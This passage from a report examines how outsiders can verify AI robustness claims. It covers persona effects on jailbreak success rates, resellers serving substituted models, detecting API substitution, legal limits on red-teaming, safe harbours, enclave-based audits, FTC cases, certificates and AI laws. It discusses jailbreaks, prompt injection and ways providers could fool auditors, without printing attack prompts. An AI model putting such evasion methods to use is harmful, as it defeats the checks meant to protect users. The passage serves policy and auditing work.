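Park and colleagues report that in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the model easier to break. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the differences between the six prompts were random, one of the five personalities would still have had the highest rate in five out of six combinations, or about 17.5 of the 21. The largest changes are much more convincing, since chance would almost never raise the number of successes from one to 29.

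Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects. Attacks on Llama-2-13B succeeded 14% of the time by default, 64% when it was prompted to act as a philosophy tutor and 4% when it was prompted to act as a performance engineer. Rewording a prompt also changed the rate, from 6% with the original prompt for an agreeable personality to an average of 18.4% across ten paraphrases of it. A tester therefore needs the full text of the system prompt to repeat a result, because a summary may not be enough.

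The ranking of two models can also reverse. In the default state, one attack succeeded 88% of the time against Llama-3-8B and 90% against Llama-3.1-8B. With the extraverted personality, the rates were 80% and 38%. If a company tells its support bot to be cheerful, the published ranking might therefore not apply to that bot.

All seven models are small and fairly old, and they ran without the filters that commercial products have, so the changes in a current product may be smaller. The five personalities also cover only a few of the states that customers create through long conversations, saved preferences and connected tools.

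### Checking which model an API serves

Outsiders also need to know that they are testing the right model. Some vendors do not sell access in certain countries, and many researchers there use resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested 24 models sold by three of the resellers, using a method that identifies a model from its answers to selected questions. Eleven failed, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

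The resellers' models were sometimes less harmful than the official ones and sometimes nearly twice as harmful by the researchers' measure. A jailbreak study that used a reseller could therefore make the official model look better or worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues caution that identifying a model from its answers is probabilistic, and that their results do not prove intent or extend to the other 14 services.

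More subtle substitutions are harder to detect. A provider can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish original models' text from quantized models' text, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of many replies worked better for large models. For smaller ones, it detected the quantized version less than 20% of the time and often only about 5%, the false-alarm rate the researchers had allowed.

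A dishonest provider can also send most requests to the genuine model and only a few to the cheap one, or recognise an auditor's questions and send those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, a 2025 paper, proposes detecting such substitution by ranking each API reply among many replies to the same prompt from a trusted copy of the model. If the API serves the same model, every rank is equally likely, so an excess of high or low ranks suggests a substitute. The prompts can resemble ordinary use, which makes them harder for the provider to recognise.

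Honest providers also change settings that affect every reply, such as how randomly the model chooses words. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish these changes from the occasional substitution of another model. It assumes that a settings change shifts the whole batch of replies, whereas occasional substitution produces a few replies that would be very unusual for the claimed model. The company reports that this method detects low rates of substitution with few queries.

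These comparisons need a trusted copy of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it as the reference, but the only reference for Claude or GPT is the vendor's own service. An outsider can therefore check a reseller's version of GPT against OpenAI's, but has no independent copy for checking OpenAI itself. The outsider could still compare OpenAI's replies from one month to the next. A difference would suggest a change, but would not show whether it affected robustness.

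### Contracts and computer-misuse law

Even an outsider with the right model may not have permission to attack it. OpenAI forbids users of its consumer services to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which appears to cover every successful jailbreak. OpenAI has used almost the same words in an agreement for business and API customers. The consumer terms do not expressly ban publishing benchmark results, but they prohibit automated extraction of output, and a test with thousands of prompts would be hard to run by hand. OpenAI may suspend or close the account of anyone who breaks the terms, and the user can appeal. Separate terms apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

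*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. It withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot judge how often this happened or whether each suspension was reasonable. Even a small risk of suspension can strongly deter a researcher who needs the same account for other projects. Many researchers preferred to study models such as Meta's Llama, which they could run on their own computers without risking an account. That preference may help explain why so much of the public evidence, including the study by Park and colleagues, concerns open-weight models that few businesses would now choose.

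Two American laws add to the uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation or exceeds the access it has authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical controls on access to copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that applying the first law to attacks on AI models is complicated. Their examples of legal action against testers come mainly from ordinary software security, so account suspensions are the better-documented problem in AI.

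The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to CyberScoop. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether getting a chatbot to write hate speech counts as security research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security researchers but had not done the same for people who study AI safety.

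### Safe harbours for testers

Longpre and colleagues propose that vendors make two commitments. In a legal safe harbour, the vendor promises not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. It treats their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim under Section 1201, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. In a technical safe harbour, the vendor makes reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and offers appeals and reinstatement if it penalises one by mistake.

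In return, researchers would attack only the systems the vendor has listed, avoid harming users or looking at their data, and report flaws promptly. They could publish after an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Longpre and colleagues would base protection on what people did, which a court could examine afterwards, so a criminal who claimed to be a researcher but used a jailbreak to commit fraud would get none. This works better for lawsuits than for account bans, because a vendor that sees a dangerous request has to decide at once whether to block the user. For that reason, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

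In 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for traditional security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher whose results embarrassed either company would have had to rely on that company's goodwill for protection.

Among the large vendors, OpenAI has the clearest public record of extending protection to AI research. It added research on model safety to its safe harbour after reading a draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues. It also promised to protect research on "model issues" in its rules on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, though those rules may have changed. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the bounty covers prompt injection by third parties and data theft. OpenAI's separate policy on technical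 vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks, which the company asks people to report through other channels.

HackerOne (2026) has written a standard safe harbour for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from their terms, and to support them if someone else makes a claim against them. It covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a shop that adopted it could not authorise an attack on the OpenAI model behind its chatbot. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but does not name any company that has adopted the safe harbour.

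### Verifying a result without revealing the test

Permission to test doesn't give an outsider access to the vendor's attacks or model. Cryptography can allow some checks while both remain secret. The simplest check uses a hash function, which turns a file into a short code. Finding another file with the same code is practically impossible. A tester can publish the hash of a secret set of attacks before the test. Later, an auditor who sees the attacks in confidence can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody changed them after seeing the results.

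A hash doesn't prevent a vendor from choosing among several tests. Suppose that attacks succeed 2% of the time and the vendor publishes hashes for 20 sets of 100 independent attacks. The chance of no successes on a given set is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one of the 20 sets gives a perfect score is

$$1-(1-0.13)^{20}\approx 94\%.$$

The vendor could then reveal only that set. To prevent this, it would have to publish a result for every hash.

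A hash also doesn't show that anyone ran the test honestly. One solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a vendor prove that a model with a particular hash produced a particular output, without revealing the model. Cai and colleagues note that such proofs still require much more computation for large models.

Secure hardware is faster. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure around a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. A vendor and a tester who do not trust each other could use it as follows:

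1. The tester and a regulator agree on the test program and the data, which in a robustness test would include the attacks.
2. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software and the key.
3. The vendor and the tester check the attestation. The vendor then encrypts the model and the tester encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can read either of them.
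4. The enclave decrypts both, calculates their hashes, runs the test and produces one overall result.
5. The enclave signs a second attestation that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the data, and publishes it in a public log.
6. When a customer uses the model later, another enclave confirms that the model's hash matches the one in the log and signs each reply.

The log then certifies which model got which result on which test, and the customer can verify that the same model is answering. That would solve the problem of unstable names for everything inside the enclave. The vendor could still change a filter or system prompt left outside the enclave without affecting the hash.

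Everyone also has to trust the maker of the hardware. The prototype ran on enclaves from Amazon's cloud business, and Amazon also develops AI models. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that an attestation does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system, so an audit of an Amazon model would be more convincing on another company's hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several kinds of enclave. This makes a false result harder to produce, but it also gives a thief more places to steal the model or the attacks from.

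The prototype ran a small Llama model at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics processor, about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect that secure graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times. Memory limits also forced them to quantize the model. An attestation can prove that the quantized model came from the full one, but not that the two are equally robust.

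Even a perfect attestation can't show that the attacks were strong enough, because the enclave runs whatever test the parties load into it. If they had loaded GPT-5 Mini and the standard AgentDojo attack, the log would have correctly recorded a 0% success rate, even though adaptive attacks on that model usually worked. The tester could also publish the sealed attacks' success rate on an undefended model, but that would not show how well the product would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

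The test program could include an automated attacker that learns from its failures, but at the prototype's speed, 800 attempts with 500-token replies would take about 60 hours for a single scenario. Human attackers would need to see how the product responds, but this procedure reveals only the overall result.

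## Advertising law, certificates and required audits

Most buyers will never run a vendor's product in a sealed enclave or have the skill to attack it themselves. They depend on advertising regulators, certifiers, insurers, legislatures and other institutions that can demand evidence from vendors. Some ask for test results, while others only check that the vendor has a procedure and follows it.

### Evidence before the advertisement

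In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against deceptive advertising. Under a 1984 policy statement, it expects advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before they publish it. "Blocks 99% of prompt injections" is an objective claim, because evidence could support or contradict it. "A smarter way to stay safe" is probably too vague to count as one.

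The amount of evidence required depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of obtaining proof, and what experts consider reasonable. A company selling an agent that can move money would therefore need better evidence than one selling an agent that suggests recipes. An advertiser that cites specific proof, for example with the phrase "tests prove", must have at least that much proof. A vendor that advertises 500 failed attacks by independent experts needs records of all 500, and the experts must be independent as readers would reasonably understand the word.

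A vendor that makes a claim without a reasonable basis breaks the law, even if later tests support the claim. The FTC may decide not to bring a case if they do. If a researcher successfully attacks a product a month after the advertisement, the attack may show that the claim is false, but it doesn't show that the vendor's earlier testing was inadequate.

The FTC asks companies for this evidence privately and rarely reveals an investigation before it ends. The rule therefore lets a regulator check a claim but gives customers and rival researchers no right to see the evidence.

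### The case against IntelliVision

The FTC has applied this rule to a claim that attackers could not trick an AI product. IntelliVision, a California company, sold face-recognition software that people used to unlock a home security system and a smart-home control panel. The company claimed on its website that its anti-spoofing technology "ensures the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image".

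The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that IntelliVision's testing was insufficient to support this "unqualified claim". It also alleges that the company had not tested how well the technology worked for different demographic groups. The FTC did not describe anyone fooling the software with a photo. It didn't need to, because it charged that the claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, and any one of these would have been enough.

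This makes an absolute claim hard for a seller to defend. To refute "cannot be fooled", an outsider has to find an attack that works, but the FTC only has to show that the seller's evidence is inadequate. Ordinary test results will always be inadequate for such a claim.

A separate charge shows how much public tests can help. IntelliVision had told trade customers that its software was among the most accurate on the market, but the FTC found that the algorithms it had submitted to NIST were not in the top 100 on one measure of error. NIST publishes its results, so anyone could have checked the accuracy claim. For the claim about photos and videos, the FTC relied on what it found in the company's own evidence.

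The FTC announced a settlement with IntelliVision in December 2024. It received no public comments and voted 5-0 to make the settlement final. The law firm Faegre Drinker dates the order to January 8, 2025. IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on how much testing its claim required.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* forbids the company to make claims about how well its software detects spoofing unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. Qualified people must carry out and evaluate the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate and reliable. The company must document:

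- the dates, methods and results of all the tests
- the number and source of the images, and of the people in them
- whether the tests checked that a living person was in front of the camera
- any changes made to the images, such as different lighting
- anything that calls the results into question or contradicts them

The last requirement is especially useful because a vendor that ran twenty tests and advertised the best one would have to keep records of the other nineteen. The FTC can demand these records on ten days' notice. But the order doesn't require an outside tester, publication of the results, or an attacker who adapts to the software, so IntelliVision could comply with a well-run internal test that only the FTC would see.

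The order lasts 20 years and imposes no fine. When the FTC announced the settlement, it said each violation of the order could cost IntelliVision up to $51,744.

Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, supported the anti-spoofing charge "without reservation" in a statement published in the Federal Register (2024). On IntelliVision's separate claim to have "zero gender or racial bias", he argued that a company that leaves an ambiguous word undefined must be able to support every reasonable interpretation of it. The same reasoning could apply to "resists prompt injection". If reasonable customers think this includes jailbreaks, evidence only about planted instructions would not be enough to support the claim. A vendor can avoid this problem by specifying the attacks it tested. It also has much less to prove if it admits that its safeguard is no guarantee, as Anthropic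 did about auto mode.

### Enforcement in 2026

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs the FTC to review earlier investigations and orders, and to change any that unduly burden innovation. *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, by the lawyer Anthony DiResta, gives the example of the FTC's decision to set aside its order against the AI company Rytr. But Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* concludes that the agency still pursues companies that make false statements about what their AI products can do.

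Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) reports that the FTC began more than a dozen cases of this kind in 2025. Many involved claims made to other businesses. The same rules apply to those claims, which matters for guardrail products because nearly all their customers are companies. The FTC also charged some companies for supplying misleading sales material that other firms passed on, so a vendor could be liable for robustness claims it writes for resellers.

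In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms over false claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". The three firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total. IntelliVision remains the closer precedent, because the Cox case concerned whether the service did what its sellers promised, not whether it could withstand an attack.

The FTC is also investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for possible unfair or deceptive acts. A senior FTC official confirmed the inquiry on September 30, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency later subpoenaed both companies for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing materials. The FTC could use these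 to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew, but the subpoenas don't show that either company did anything wrong.

### A European rule for comparisons

European law gives customers more help with comparative claims. An advertisement may compare a product with an identifiable competitor's only on "verifiable" features. In *Lidl Belgium v Colruyt* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice considered a supermarket that advertised lower overall prices than its rivals' without listing every price. It held that the advertiser must tell people where and how they can readily examine the details, so that they can check the comparison themselves or have someone with the necessary skill do so.

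Suppose a vendor's European advertisement says that attacks succeed one-tenth as often on its assistant as on a named rival's. Under this rule, the vendor would struggle to keep the whole test secret, though a court might still let it show the attacks only to a qualified expert. The ruling concerned grocery prices, which are much easier to inspect than a test of AI robustness, but it at least gives someone other than a regulator a way to check the claim.

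### Certificates for face recognition

When IntelliVision began making its claim about photos and videos in late 2018, laboratories could already test such claims using an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3. It covers how to test whether a biometric system can detect a "presentation attack", in which someone shows the sensor a fake. For face recognition, the fake might be a printed photo, a video on a screen, or a paper, latex or silicone mask. The standard calls each type of fake a "species".

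The tester presents each species many times and counts the fakes that the system accepts as real people. Let $N$ be the number of attempts with one species, and let $r_i$ be 1 if the system recognises attempt $i$ as an attack and 0 if it doesn't. The attack presentation classification error rate, or APCER, is

$$\text{APCER}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i.$$

The tester calculates this rate separately for each species and reports the highest rate among attacks of similar difficulty. An average would hide a serious weakness. If a system catches every photo and video but accepts 30% of paper masks, its average error over three equally tested species is only 10%, but an attacker can choose to use a paper mask and succeed 30% of the time.

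The standard also measures how often the system wrongly treats a real person as a fake. It has separate tests for the fake detector alone and for the complete system, which must also match the face to the right person.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines how to measure and report these errors but sets no pass mark, so laboratories and certification schemes choose their own. The American laboratory iBeta, for example, offers tests at several levels of difficulty. Level 1 uses cheap fakes that need little expertise, and Level 2 uses better ones that take more money and time to make. A typical Level 1 test of face recognition makes 150 attempts with each of six kinds of fake, and the product has to stop all 900.

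If none of the 150 attempts with a species succeeds, the upper bound on the error rate for that species is about 2%, or somewhat higher because the laboratory uses a limited number of fakes and people. A Level 1 pass would have supported a claim such as "stopped all 900 attacks with photos, videos and simple masks" well, but not IntelliVision's word "cannot".

A certificate of this kind also doesn't cover attacks that bypass the camera. In an injection attack, which is unrelated to prompt injection, the attacker feeds false video directly into the software. Testers who only hold fakes up to a camera cannot detect this weakness. European standards bodies published a separate specification for testing injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024. A buyer who sees "ISO 30107-3 compliant" on a website also needs to check the test level, the software version and the device, since a different camera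 may give different results.

### What language-based agents lack

Spoofing tests work reasonably well because the problem has clear limits. Agents that read and act on text have few of these advantages.

| Condition | Spoofing test for face recognition | Test of a language-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks come in recognisable types | Photos, screens and masks | Any wording, in anything the agent reads |
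| Success is easy to judge | The system accepts the fake or rejects it | Sending a file may be theft or a normal task |
| Each attack costs something | Someone has to make the fake and present it | Copying a text that works costs almost nothing |
| The attacker has one way in | The camera | Emails, web pages, files, tools and the user |
| The tested version stays the same | A laboratory can record the software and device | A vendor can change a hosted system under the same name |

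A certifier could recreate some of these conditions by narrowing the claim. It could certify that a named version of an assistant did not forward private mail in response to hostile emails, and report results separately for each kind of attack. It could also grade attacks by the effort they require, as iBeta does, perhaps using the expert hours that UK AISI reports. But the list of attack types would remain incomplete, because an attacker can invent a new wording without needing a new material.

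### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup launched in 2025, offers AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. It has more than 50 requirements covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. AIUC publishes the standard, so outsiders can read what a certified company has to do.

Schellman, the first accredited auditor for AIUC-1, describes how certification works. AIUC first helps the company fix any gaps in its policies and technology. It then tests the agent in production for risks that include prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe use of tools. Finally, Schellman reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. The standards body BSI also offers the certification. Its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the certification as a combination of adversarial testing and audit.

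AIUC's certification goes further than most because testers attack the product. A press release reposted by the radio station KBEW 98 Country says that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, and that AIUC tests agents every quarter. Quarterly tests reduce the problem of products changing after they are tested, but an update released the day after a test could still go untested for three months.

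The number of scenarios is a poor measure of how hard the test is, as the GPT-5 Mini experiment showed. Scenarios based on past incidents are a sensible check against known attacks, but a buyer would need to know whether the tester adapts them to each product. Some of the thousands of scenarios also test for ordinary errors, such as hallucinations (invented facts), rather than manipulation.

A pass also doesn't show how often attacks succeeded. According to the notes for Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with guests from AIUC and Schellman, a company either passes the adversarial scans or doesn't. If the pass mark allowed 1% of attacks to succeed, a product could fail 50 of 5,000 scenarios and receive the same certificate as one that failed none. Buyers should ask for the success rate of each type of attack, the number of tries and the pass mark. They will also rarely hear about products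 that failed, since companies have no reason to announce it. The AMTSO plan at least lists products whose results are missing.

AIUC writes the standard, helps companies meet it and runs the attacks, and these roles could conflict. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and gives no advice, which provides some separation, but its decision depends partly on AIUC's test results. An auditor who checks only that AIUC ran the tests as described cannot tell whether the attacks were strong enough.

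#### The link to insurance

AIUC uses insurance to answer doubts about its incentives. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* describes a package that combines the certificate, repeated testing, and insurance priced according to the audit. The podcast links the insurance to Lloyd's of London and argues that the tester has "skin in the game". If easy tests let weak products through, their insurer will have to pay more claims.

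In an interview with Fortune (2025), AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist compares this to other industries, where insurers helped create the laboratories that test electrical appliances and the crash tests for cars. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," he said.

The incentive is limited because an insurer needs to predict losses, not prevent them. If it expects one customer in 50 to suffer a $100,000 loss in a year, any premium above $2,000 covers the expected claims, even though attackers regularly succeed. The policy may also exclude some losses or cap the payout. The incentive falls mainly on the company that bears the losses, which may not be the one that runs the tests.

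Insuring AI agents differs from insuring cars because a single new attack on a popular model could affect hundreds of insured agents on the same day, while one driver's accident rarely causes another's. Insurers also have decades of car accident records but very few records for agents. A low premium would be evidence that an insurer with money at risk considers a product safe, but premiums are usually private.

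### A certificate for management

Another certificate applies to the company instead of the product. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing the development and use of AI. An auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks, set objectives and reviewed its performance. The standard includes controls on testing, but the company decides which tests suit its systems and what results are acceptable.

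A company could therefore hold the certificate even if attacks on its agent succeed half the time, provided it had assessed that risk and managed it through a documented process. A buyer can reasonably treat the certificate as evidence that the vendor is organised, which may help it fix flaws faster. But "ISO 42001 certified" on a page about prompt injection describes the vendor's procedures, and the auditor need not have tested the product with any hostile emails.

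### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal requirement for robustness. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets credit, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The article mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, and the latter category is broad enough to include many prompt injections.

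The developer must state the system's accuracy, and the method used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 adds that the instructions must give the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the developer has tested and that users can expect. This would replace a vague claim with one that customers could compare with their experience.

Neither article sets a maximum attack success rate or specifies how many attempts an attacker should get. Article 15 asks the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that legislators knew these were missing. The article requires robustness, but for most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the developer assesses its own compliance. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, which can run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the developer's.

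An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 15 will not cover most general chatbots and coding agents. Their developers may fall under Article 55, which requires companies with the most powerful general models to carry out and document adversarial testing. The article does not require them to achieve any particular result or to publish how often attacks succeed.

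### Illinois and its annual audits

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

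Each developer must publish and follow a "framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the central requirement as "an independent audit of compliance". The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report on whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations, and the quality of its internal controls.

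The Act doesn't require the auditor to attack a model. If a framework promised 1,000 hours of attempted jailbreaks before each release, the auditor could check that the work took place, and a developer that skipped it would be in breach. If the framework promised only a brief test, the developer could pass the audit by running one.

The scope is also narrow. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A jailbreak that helped someone build a biological weapon would count, but an injected instruction that emptied one company's bank account normally would not.

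The rules on independence are stricter than those for most commissioned tests. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can. Outsiders would know about a bad finding even if they could not read all the details.

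SB 315 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. This could apply to an advertisement claiming that nobody could jailbreak a model's protections against biological misuse. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer might escape liability for an incorrect claim if it was based on serious tests.

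### California's proposals and the White House accord

Two California bills introduced in 2025 focused on the people who check AI systems. One 2025 version of SB 813 would let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, who could then use their certification as a defence in some injury lawsuits. The plan each organisation submitted would determine whether the models were tested by attacking them. A weak plan could be worse than none, because a developer would gain legal protection from a certificate that showed little about its product.

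AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give people a way to report misconduct. This might help a buyer identify an auditor with a record of poor work. The bill wouldn't require a vendor to commission an audit of its robustness claims, or set how strong the attacks used in an audit must be.

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are mostly ways to supervise a company, so an auditor could confirm that they exist without measuring how often attacks succeed.

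House Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments "voluntary", and Trump said they were "morally" binding, ABC News reported. A company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring the accord. But if it advertised that an outside auditor had checked its safeguards, it would be making an objective claim, and the FTC could ask for the evidence.
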